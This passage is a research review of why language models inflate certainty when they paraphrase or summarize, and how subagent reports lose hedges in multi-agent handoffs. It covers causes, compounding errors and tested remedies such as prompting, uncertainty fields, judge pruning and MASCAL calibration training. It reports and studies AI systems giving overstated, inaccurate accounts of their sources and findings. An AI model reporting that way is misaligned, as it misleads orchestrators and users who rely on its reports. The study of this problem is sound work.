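No study discussed here establishes why models strengthen claims when they rewrite them. Researchers have proposed several causes: pressure to be brief, the model's own assessment of a claim, randomness in word choice, patterns in its training texts, later training on human preferences, and the wording of the request. Several of these could operate at once, and nearly all the evidence comes from one model rewriting one text at a time. Each explanation can be tested by experiment, and researchers have run a few of those experiments.

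### Saving words

A sentence usually still reads well without its hedge, so a model that has to shorten a text may cut the hedge first. If this were the whole explanation, a rewrite as long as its source would sound no more certain than the source.

Belem and colleagues used a regression to predict whether a rewrite sounded more certain than its source, based on its change in length, its similarity in meaning to the source, the task and the model. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain (coefficient −0.96), but news style also raised the likelihood at a given length (0.74). If the regression is logistic and measures length as a fraction of the source, as is common, a rewrite 20% shorter than its source has about 1.2 times the odds of sounding more certain. News style multiplies the odds by about 2.1, roughly what the regression would predict from cutting three-quarters of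 the words.

They also separately analyzed rewrites whose length was within one word of the source. In news style, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of these. Across news rewrites of any length, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 49.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 48.6%. If those two are among the several models, matching the length made almost no difference to how often they raised certainty. The direction of the change varied a good deal between models and tasks in the length-matched subset, so these results don't support one figure for all models.

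A paraphrase can strengthen a claim without shortening it or removing a hedge. One source reads "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact." Gemini wrote that "our analysis proves" the meal had a widespread and long-term impact. Only the change from "show" to "proves" makes the claim stronger.

A tight word limit probably gives a subagent a much stronger reason to cut long qualifications than to cut hedges. Changing "may be" to "is" saves one word, but cutting "in the 12 log files I opened, all from one server" saves eleven, and cutting a note that the integration tests did not run saves a sentence. Belem and colleagues measured only how certain a text sounds, so their result does not show whether compression explains the loss of sample sizes and notes about what nobody checked.

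### The model's own opinion of the claim

A model might state a claim more firmly when it already treats the claim as true and more cautiously when it doesn't. Its summary would then reflect the model's view instead of the author's. This would be a serious problem for an orchestrator, which would receive its subagent's opinion attributed to the source.

Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings. For each finding, they collected the model's stance and its certainty and combined them into one score for how far the model supported or opposed the claim. They then compared the scores with the direction and size of the changes in the rewrites, using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving aside a correction for ties, this takes every pair of findings and counts the pairs that the two measures put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

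$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The correlation between how much the model supported a claim and how much it strengthened that claim was about −0.1. In roughly 45% of pairs, the claim the model supported more was also the one it strengthened more, and in 55% the reverse was true. If the model strengthened claims because it believed them, the correlation would be clearly positive.

This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model's answer when asked about a claim may differ from whatever influences its wording during a rewrite. The radiology results also weaken the explanation. A model can hardly have a prior opinion on whether a particular patient has fluid around the lungs, yet the models strengthened many sentences about such findings.

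Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort scientific findings more than radiology sentences because they have seen similar scientific claims in training and may fall back on familiar phrasings. A model could do this even with a claim it rejects, so the belief test doesn't address this explanation. If the suggestion is right, a subagent that reads published papers may distort its sources more than one that reads a company's own log files, which were not in its training data. Nobody has compared the two.

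### Randomness in choosing words

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favors the highest scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At low temperatures, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most likely token each time, which is called greedy decoding. If random sampling caused hedges to disappear, greedy decoding should prevent most of the losses.

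The two large studies disagree about what happens.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Task | Summaries of scientific abstracts | One-sentence paraphrases and news rewrites of scientific findings |
| Settings compared | Temperature 0 and 0.7 | Temperature 0 and 1, with the second drawing only from the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability |
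| What counted | A conclusion with a generic, present-tense or action-guiding claim | Any change in how certain the text sounds |
| Judge | Human coders | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Result at temperature 0 | 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion | 9% to 20% more distortion, mostly toward greater certainty |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that broad conclusions were 76% less likely at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.24, so it describes a fall in odds, not probability. If 60% of a model's summaries had a broad conclusion at 0.7, the same odds ratio would lower that to about 26%, a fall of a little over half. Their published standard error gives a 95% interval of 50% to 88% lower odds. The estimate rests on 400 summaries at temperature 0, out of 4,900 in total.

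Belem and colleagues found the opposite in each of the five models, with the largest increase for Llama 3.3. They note that earlier work found that lower temperatures reduced other kinds of distortion, but they do not cite the 2025 result on broad conclusions.

Both results could be correct, because lowering the temperature makes a model choose the wording it already favors more often. Suppose a model choosing between "is" and "may be" writes "is" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would write "is" 64% of the time at 0.7 and always at 0. If the percentages were reversed, it would always write "may be" at 0. A lower temperature would therefore reduce inflation where the model favors the cautious wording and increase it where the model favors the firm wording. The favored wording may well differ between a summary of a medical abstract and a sentence for a newspaper.

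That is a conjecture, and the studies differ too much to test it. They used different models, tasks and measures, and started from different higher temperatures. To settle the matter, researchers would need to score one set of outputs, from the same models at several temperatures, for both scope and certainty.

In Belem and colleagues' tests, the distortion continued under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Chance may affect how often a hedge disappears, but the tendency to drop hedges comes from the probabilities the model assigns.

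### Habits from the training text

Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn how doubt is usually expressed in each kind of writing and apply those conventions whatever the source text says. Science journalism tends to use firm, attention-grabbing statements, radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt, and academic authors hedge by professional custom.

Learned conventions fit the two broadest patterns in the data, since news rewrites changed certainty more often than paraphrases did and radiology sentences changed less often than scientific ones. They fit the academic abstracts badly. The prompts for those asked for an academic tone, which should have encouraged hedging, yet the models strengthened claims several times as often as they weakened them. Learned conventions also can't explain why the models changed certainty so much more often than human science writers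 did, unless the models exaggerate the style they imitate.

Ulmer and colleagues offer some evidence that models tend to use words more when those words are more common in text. They counted expressions of certainty in several collections of text and found large differences between kinds of writing. Newspapers used "100%" exceptionally often, frequently when quoting people who were completely certain, while "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

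They then ranked words such as "probably" by how often each appeared in these collections and in the answers of six commercial models. The rankings matched moderately well, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.53. The match was weaker for percentages, from 0.06 to 0.47. Ulmer and colleagues could not tell whether the models had trained on these collections, and "probably" may be common in both because it is common in English. The models were also answering exam-style questions, with no source text to be faithful to.

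Models may also have learned the habit from scientists. Peters and Chin-Yee cite evidence that researchers in many fields generalize beyond their samples, and suggest that models have picked this up from human writing, as they pick up gender or political bias. The suggestion concerns the scope of claims and may not extend to hedges, which academic authors use freely.

### Training on human preferences

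After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If these people prefer confident answers, the language model will learn to give them.

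*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty and often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is right. It relies on a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues for the second claim. Even if raters behave this way, it doesn't follow that a model will remove someone else's hedge from a text it summarizes.

Reward models provide more direct evidence. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that reward models scored plain statements higher than statements containing words such as "certainly", and gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. Training on such scores would encourage a model to delete "may" but not to replace "show" with "proves", so it could explain only some of the confidence added in rewriting. Leng and colleagues (2025) found a bias toward highly certain answers both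 in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Ulmer and colleagues also cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that training on human feedback improved the calibration of the confidence figures that models state in their answers but worsened that of their token probabilities. Preference training may therefore make a model's wording more confident while making the percentages it states better calibrated.

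The problem could begin even earlier, in the sample conversations that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Ulmer and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four such datasets and sorted the expressions of certainty by whether they strengthen a claim, weaken it, or are neutral or ambiguous. Strengthening expressions outnumbered weakening ones in every dataset except Tülu 3. But in every dataset except Aya, most expressions were neutral or ambiguous, so the imbalance comes from a minority of them.

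Peters and Chin-Yee propose a way to test whether tuning for helpfulness causes overgeneralization. If it does, a model still in development should overgeneralize less than a finished one. ChatGPT-4.5 was a "research preview" when they tested it, and it overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single model, and a preview that already works as a chat assistant has been through a good deal of this tuning.

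Another proposed explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new disrupts a skill the model already had. Both ideas might explain why newer models often did worse than their predecessors. But successive models also differ in size, training text and much else, so we can't tell from the trend which difference was responsible.

Some evidence points in the other direction. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 150 human essays with 75 by four recent models and found that "performed hesitancy" was about twice as dense in the models' essays. He uses the term for wording that sounds uncertain without giving the reader any grounds for the doubt. He distinguishes it from markers that tie a claim to evidence, such as "some studies suggest" or limiting the claim to one kind of memory.

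The amount of hedging in the models' essays would be surprising if preference training simply suppressed every expression of doubt. It makes more sense if models learn to sound thoughtful in general while dropping the specific qualifications that training penalizes. But the prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors wrote for magazines and websites without that instruction. The models also weren't summarizing a source, so the essays can't show whether they would preserve its doubts. The essays show only that current models hedge readily when the task invites it.

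No study discussed here shows that preference training makes models inflate certainty when they rewrite text. Belem and colleagues say this about the earlier work, which looked at answers to questions. A direct test would give the same texts to a model before and after this training and compare the changes in certainty. The model follows instructions poorly before the training, so it would need several worked examples in its prompt, and those examples could influence how it hedges.

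### What the request asks for

People who ask for a summary usually want to know what someone found, so a model that leaves out the doubts may be following the prompt. For this reason, the prompts in Belem and colleagues' experiments are worth examining closely.

The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that follows this instruction has to reword hedges too, and the new wording may be stronger. The prompt for paraphrasing radiology sentences had no such rule, and the prompt for simplifying them included instructions to preserve all clinical information and omit nothing medically important. The instructions could therefore explain some of the difference between science and medicine. They can't explain all of it, because the prompt for paraphrasing whole radiology reports also included the rule against copying,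 and certainty still rarely changed.

The prompt for summarizing abstracts is closer to what an orchestrator might write. Its instructions were to focus on the main finding and to mention the data, method or setting only if the reader needed them to understand it. Readers seldom need the sample size to understand a finding, but they often need it to decide whether to trust it. The published figures combine these summaries with paraphrases of whole abstracts, so they don't show how much the prompt's wording contributed.

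A change in social setting can alter how much doubt a model expresses. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions with and without roles to play, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. With no role, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. In roles with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. How well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy also varied widely from one role to another.

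An orchestrator's instructions set up this kind of relationship whether or not the developer intends it. "Find out whether the library is faster" and "tell me what could go wrong if we rely on this library" might produce different reports from the same benchmark. Ulmer and colleagues studied questions that each model answered alone, so this example is only an inference from their result. The closest evidence from agent systems is Codex's compaction prompt, which calls for progress and decisions but not uncertainty, and nobody has measured the effect of that omission.

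### Why small losses add up

Even if a model drops few hedges in one rewrite, a chain of agents can drop many. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain than the original hardly changed. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

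One radiology finding began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions". In later versions, "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present". Each paraphrase is close to the text just before it, but the model that wrote the last version did not have the original "could", so it had no reason to put the doubt back.

This makes the process partly one-way. In the radiology sentences, rewrites that had become more certain than the original rarely returned to its level of certainty, while those that had become less certain were more likely to end up overstated. Still, sentences were strengthened more slowly than a fixed rate would imply. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence and later ones never undid it, 67% of sentences would be stronger after five rounds, but only 40% were. Some sentences are evidently harder to strengthen, perhaps because they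 contained no hedge.

The radiology texts also contained more expressions of uncertainty, 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the different patterns but do not demonstrate it. If this is the reason, careful reports would lose the most hedges in a long chain of agents, because they contain the most.

### Which causes have evidence in agents

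Of the causes discussed here, only compression has been tested directly in handoffs. In Wang and colleagues' privacy scenarios, models preserved hedges much less often under a 25-word limit than in ordinary formats. The matched-length results suggest that a longer limit would not be enough to prevent overstatement, since models also strengthen verbs when they have room for every word of the original.

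The model's opinion of the claim is the weakest candidate, although nobody has tested it on subagents' reports. Random sampling isn't the source of inflated confidence in rewriting, and it is still unclear whether a lower temperature helps or harms. Learned style and preference training are both plausible causes, but they are hard to separate because every assistant model someone might use as a subagent has been through both kinds of training. The role-playing experiment indirectly supports an effect of the request. Wang and colleagues got better results with a template that had room for context, which suggests that this effect extends to handoffs.

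An experiment on agents could separate some of these causes with little effort. Researchers could have a subagent write a report many times from the same working notes, such as those from the invented cache benchmark, changing only the word limit, the temperature or the orchestrator's question. Any difference in which qualifications reached the report would then come from that change.

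## What keeps qualifications in a report?

No remedy researchers have tried keeps every qualification. The easiest add a sentence to a prompt, and the hardest retrain the models or change what they pass to each other. Most of the tests used rewriting tasks or questions with short answers, so they are only indirect evidence about subagents' reports.

### Asking for it in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep the source's level of certainty. Belem and colleagues tried this on their paraphrases and news rewrites of scientific findings. They added instructions to the prompt one at a time, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to add unsupported content, and not to change how certain the text sounds. With all three instructions, the five models' average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

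The first two instructions did little about overstatement. As the researchers added them, the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the source fell from 26.7% to 25.8% and then to 24.6%, and overstatement stayed 1.4 times as common as understatement. The third instruction cut the share to 19.4% and the ratio to 1.0. The share that sounded less certain than the source fell only from 23.9% to 20.7% over all three steps. Belem and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting rebalances the errors more than it prevents them.

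Balanced errors help someone who averages over hundreds of summaries, but they do little for an orchestrator that has to act on one finding. Of every ten findings it receives, about two would still sound too firm and two too weak, and it couldn't tell which. Some of this 40% error rate is probably noise from the judge, but the rate for news rewrites is well above the rate for human-written news.

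A less specific request can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of prompts. The other asked the model to avoid inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 had one.

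| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

In their regression, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio about 1.9, 95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference.

Nobody has tested why asking for accuracy made things worse. One possible reason is that "inaccuracies" suggests false statements, and changing "reduced" to "reduces" doesn't look like one. That would fit Belem and colleagues' finding that only the instruction that named certainty corrected the bias toward overstatement. If so, a developer might do better to ask a subagent for the number of runs, the conditions and anything it did not check than to ask it to be accurate. But the two studies measured different things,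 and neither tried a prompt that listed the qualifications to keep.

An extra instruction adds only a few dozen tokens. Both the reporting agent and the orchestrator need it, since an orchestrator without it can strip the hedges from a careful report. Lowering the temperature would be just as easy, but the two studies had conflicting results on whether it helps.

### A separate field for doubts

A prompt can also include a separate section for doubts, much as the report template in Wang and colleagues' privacy tests had one for context. The subagent then doesn't have to fit each doubt into the sentence that states the finding.

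*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes MASCAL, a method for training agents that answer questions together. Its prompt has separate fields for the answer, the quoted evidence, an analysis of the uncertainty, and a high or low confidence mark. In the analysis, the upstream agent, which plays the role of a subagent, has to describe what could be wrong or ambiguous, such as missing or conflicting evidence or another possible reading of the question.

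The agent must not change its answer while it writes the analysis, and it must say so if it finds no uncertainty. The second rule lets a reader tell an agent that looked for problems from one that skipped the step, like the agent in Fei and colleagues' study that never filled in its field for the weakest point. Quoting the evidence word for word also preserves hedges such as "may".

Because the design removes every qualifier from the answer, an orchestrator that copies only the answer field loses all the doubt. MASCAL itself may not pass on the written analysis, since the paper defines the report as the subtask, the answer, the supporting rationale and a probability, but not the analysis. The paper also doesn't test the four-part format against free text, so the design is plausible, but nobody has measured its effect on hedges.

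*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* describes a case in which reporting a doubt in a separate message field changed the outcome. In this system, a subagent can pause mid-task and send the orchestrator its status (including any uncertainty), a request, and evidence from its tools. One user asked for the 2020 population estimate, according to Wikipedia as of January 1, 2021, of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after. The subagent identified the Greenland shark, but its searches returned only population figures for 2022, 2024 and 2025.

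The subagent reported that it was sure of the island but not of the estimate, asked for access to old versions of the page, and attached its search results. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, which it used to find the figure 56,081, and the system correctly answered 56,000. The three later figures all round to 57,000, so if the subagent had sent one of them without saying it was unsure, the answer would have looked plausible but been wrong.

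The status, evidence and request in the message all contributed to success on the GAIA2 benchmark, and the evidence contributed most. Without the status, the orchestrator couldn't easily tell why the subagent needed help, and without the request, it had to guess what to change.

Writing and handling these messages made up about 35% of the system's running cost per task on GAIA, a set of research questions, and 9% on GAIA2. The total cost was still 11% lower on GAIA and 36% lower on GAIA2 than that of the cheaper of two competing systems, because the orchestrator could correct a subagent before it wasted more steps. If subagents reported only once, at the end, a longer report would add cost without that saving.

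### Checking the summary against its sources

Another option is to let the model write the summary without restrictions and have a second model check it. Min and Chen tested this on compaction summaries with a method they call source-judged compaction. Software splits a summary into its entries and collects the passages from tool outputs that are relevant to them. A separate judge model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary. The software deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats the check at every compaction, because the summarizing model wrote about four new unsupported decisions or to-dos each time.

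They ran each task three times. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs when it kept its full history, worked from ordinary summaries, or worked from summaries that a judge had pruned. In the last column, the summarizing model acted as its own judge.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Separate judge | Own judge |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
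| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 60.0 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 70.5 |

When the separate judge pruned the summaries, the agents became more reliable in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, though a full history worked even better in three of them. Average success rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and fell by 1.0 point in the fourth. The judge cost $1.19 to $1.52 per 1,000 tasks. The pruned summaries were 14% to 27% shorter, so the agents used slightly fewer tokens overall.

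The summarizing model judged its own work unreliably, and in three of the four settings its pruning did more harm than good. When Min and Chen sent the same requests five times, the model changed its verdict on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for the separate judge. An orchestrator that reviews its own merged answer may have the same problem, although these experiments involved no subagents.

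Removing unsupported claims also doesn't restore lost hedges. In the cache example, the report "The library reduces latency by 12%" would pass this check, since the 12% comes straight from the benchmark output. The judge checks whether an entry has a source, and an overstated claim usually has one. Four of the entries behind Min and Chen's failed runs had sources, so no filter based on sources would have removed them.

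The check could even delete a qualification. The subagent never tested heavy load, so no tool output contains the sentence "heavy load was not tested", and a judge looking for a source might remove it. Min and Chen report a loss of this kind, in which the judge deleted a note that restricted a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of its three runs.

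To restore hedges, a judge would have to compare how certain each claim sounds in the source and in the summary, then ask for a new version where they differ. Belem and colleagues suggest this kind of feedback, as well as having a verifier choose among several candidate rewrites, but they didn't test either. If each rewrite had an independent 40% chance of distorting certainty and the judge were perfect, all three of three candidates would be distorted only

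$$0.4^3 = 0.064,$$

or 6.4%, of the time. The real rate would be higher, since a model tends to make the same change to the same sentence and people often disagree about whether certainty changed at all. Judging each pair in both orders, as Belem and colleagues did, would add six judge calls to the three rewrites.

Such a judge also needs the source, which for a subagent's report is the subagent's own notes. The orchestrator normally never sees those notes, so the comparison would have to happen before the subagent sends its report, or in software that can read the subagent's transcript.

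### Attaching a probability

MASCAL replaces most of the wording of doubt with a number. It trains a subagent to attach a calibrated probability to its answer, and then trains the next agent to use it. The number comes from the high and low confidence marks at the end of the report. Before the model writes one of them, it assigns each a score, $z_H$ and $z_L$, and software turns the difference into a probability:

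$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}.$$

Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98, so the next agent receives more than the mark itself.

An untrained model's number isn't worth much, so MASCAL rewards honest ones. If $Y$ is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the subagent receives a reward of $1 - (Y - c)^2$ for a correctly formatted report. For a subagent that is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

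$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. If the subagent is right 70% of the time, for example, it earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7 and only 0.70 by claiming to be certain. A second training signal adjusts the number directly toward the correct answer, and a third rewards the subagent for getting the answer right.

The researchers then freeze the first agent and train the next one on its actual reports, including those that are wrong. For each token $t$ that the second agent writes, software measures how much the log-probability changes when the number is missing from the report. If $s_t$ is that change in absolute terms, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and $\bar{s}$ is its average over the whole output, the token gets the weight

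$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\,(s_t - \bar{s}).$$

Training therefore has more effect at the points where the agent's behavior depends on the number, such as the decision to search again.

All the agents in the main tests were copies of Qwen3-8B. In the "handoff" test, one agent answered the first part of a question and a second agent finished it. In the "two reports" test, two agents answered the same part separately and a third used both reports. In the logic and math tests, one agent proposed a solution and another reviewed it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers as the researchers added each component and then tampered with the number in the finished system.

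| System | Handoff | Two reports | Logic | Math |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Trained only to answer correctly | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| Also trained to be calibrated | 53.3 | 56.2 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| Also passes the probability on | 55.5 | 57.3 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Also trains the next agent to use it (full MASCAL) | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Full MASCAL, probability hidden | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
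| Full MASCAL, probability random | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

On the handoff questions, the first system in the table, which uses two agents, scored lower than a single agent trained only to answer correctly (50.5%). The full method added 11.5 points to the two-agent system's score. About half of this gain came from calibration training, and only about 2 points came from passing the probability on without training the next agent to use it. Adding the components in a different order might divide the gain differently.

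The tampering tests show that the second agent relies on the probability in the report it receives. When the probability was low, the agent searched more or revised more answers. When it was hidden, the handoff system scored 50.0%, below the 53.3% of a system that had never received one. A developer who adopts this method has to make sure the probability always arrives. In the logic and math tests, hiding it did little harm because the reviewer could check the whole solution, but replacing it with a random number misled the reviewer.

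The probabilities also became more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and an agent that always says 50% scores 0.25. In the handoff test, the score for final answers was 0.45 with the system trained only to answer correctly and 0.19 with MASCAL. The score for the upstream agent's own answers fell from 0.16 to 0.10 on the multi-step questions and from 0.25 to 0.08 in math.

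Simply asking an agent how sure it is may be worse than not asking. The untrained Qwen3-8B had Brier scores above 0.34 in logic and math, so a reader would have done better to assume 50% every time. Even with calibration training, a version of MASCAL that wrote its probability as text did no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in logic (AUROC 0.50). Passing on a badly calibrated number can also be worse than passing on none. Removing the signal that calibrates the number directly lowered the system with two reports to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the system that passed no number. Larger models might state better probabilities, but the largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters.

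Calibrated confidence scores make it possible to recheck only the least certain answers, but the gains so far are modest. Sending the least confident fifth of the handoff answers back for another search raised accuracy by 0.74 points, while rechecking a random fifth lowered it by 0.17. Declining to answer worked better. When the system gave only the fifth of its answers it was most confident in, 86% to 97% were correct, depending on the test.

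The method also helped in chains longer than those used in training. On questions that needed two successive handoffs, it answered 37.9% correctly, compared with 32.4% for the system trained only on correctness. With three handoffs, the figures fell to 20.2% and 17.2%, so most answers were wrong regardless of how much confidence the agents expressed.

Training took 9 to 31 hours on eight GPUs, depending on the task, and requires questions with answers that software can mark right or wrong. A subagent's report on a cache library can't be marked that way. The researchers leave open-ended writing and teams of different models to future work. The method attaches a probability to a short answer. It doesn't keep hedges in a text, and an orchestrator can still drop the probability when it writes to the user.

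### Training models to state their doubts faithfully

Another approach is to train a model to express its own uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give each sentence of an answer a confidence score that matches how consistently they give that answer when asked repeatedly. A second step turns the scores into hedges.

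During training the model writes several answers to each question, and the software reinforces the better ones. Better means mostly that the scores fit the model's consistency, but the reward also covers correctness, calibration and format. The new element is that the model also predicts how well its scores fit. If $F_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is the share of sentences with a fitting score and $F_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the model's prediction of that share, then the quality of the prediction is

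$$Z = 1 - (F_{\mathrm{pred}} - F_{\mathrm{gold}})^2.$$

When an answer's scores fit better than average, the software multiplies that part of its learning signal by $1 + Z$, so the model learns most from answers whose quality it also rated correctly.

The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, some in mathematics and science. They scored how well expressed confidence matched consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1.

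| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | New method, scores | New method, hedges |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With a special prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The training did not reduce accuracy, but the special prompt lowered it by 3 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen3.

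The last column is the most interesting one for handoffs. It shows that almost nothing is lost when a separate model sees each sentence's score and rewrites the whole answer with hedges. This suggests that a rewriter preserves certainty better when it is given an explicit level for each sentence than when it has to infer one from the wording. An orchestrator could do the same by storing each finding with its score and choosing the hedge only when it writes the final answer. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare rewriting with and without the scores, and nobody has tried the approach with subagents.

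The method teaches a model to express doubt about its own answers, but a subagent summarizing a paper needs to preserve the uncertainty expressed in the paper, which may be unrelated to its own. Belem and colleagues propose training models on rewrites that preserve the original level of certainty, or with rewards that penalize changes to it, but they haven't tried either.

### Passing hidden states

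All of these remedies reduce the subagent's uncertainty to words or a number. A more radical idea is to pass on some of the subagent's hidden states, the internal values it computes while writing, along with its text. An orchestrator that could read them might detect uncertainty that the subagent never put into words.

This work has barely begun. Shi and colleagues found a signal of uncertainty in the hidden states of one very small model, but only a separate predictor used it. They did not pass the signal to an orchestrator, so the result doesn't show that another agent can use it to make decisions.

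Passing hidden states between models also has practical obstacles. A hidden state is meaningful only within the model that produced it, so two different models would need a trained translator between them. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally return text, not the model's internal values. A person who wanted to know why a system treated a finding as doubtful could not find the reason by reading a list of numbers.

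### Costs of keeping more

Each qualification kept in a report makes it longer. Thirty words about an untested condition take about 40 tokens, roughly a tenth of the 420-token report in Anthropic's simulated session. If twenty subagents each add that much, the orchestrator reads 800 more tokens, far fewer than if it opened one transcript to find a missing limit. The added length becomes a serious problem when a template makes every subagent fill in a limitations section, even if it has none to report.

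A required section also encourages blanket hedging. If a subagent writes "may" in front of all ten of its findings, the orchestrator can't tell which one to check. Bakhshi's essays suggest that current models readily hedge this way when the task invites it, so MASCAL's option of reporting no uncertainty is a sensible safeguard.

Numerical confidence can be just as uninformative. An agent that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the orchestrator can't use that number to tell which answers are right. Training therefore has to reward a model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, as well as for matching its average accuracy.

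Even a useful probability doesn't show why a finding is uncertain. Suppose two findings both arrive with a confidence of 0.7, one because two sources contradict each other and the other because nobody tested the library under heavy load. The orchestrator should look for a third source in the first case and order a benchmark in the second, but the number is the same. It is also unclear what 0.7 would refer to in the cache example. The subagent could be almost certain that its five runs averaged 12% faster but have no idea what happens at the service's busiest hour.

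For a report like that one, a few specific words do more than a score. The subagent could have written:

> The library probably reduces latency at light traffic. In my five runs on one machine, latency averaged 12% lower, though one run was 9% slower and I don't know why. I did not test heavy traffic.

That is 31 words, compared with 46 in the working notes and 6 in the original report. It includes who measured the gain, the number of runs and machines, and the traffic conditions, and the second sentence gives the test to run before anyone answers the team. It leaves out the other four percentages, which the orchestrator can get by resuming the subagent.
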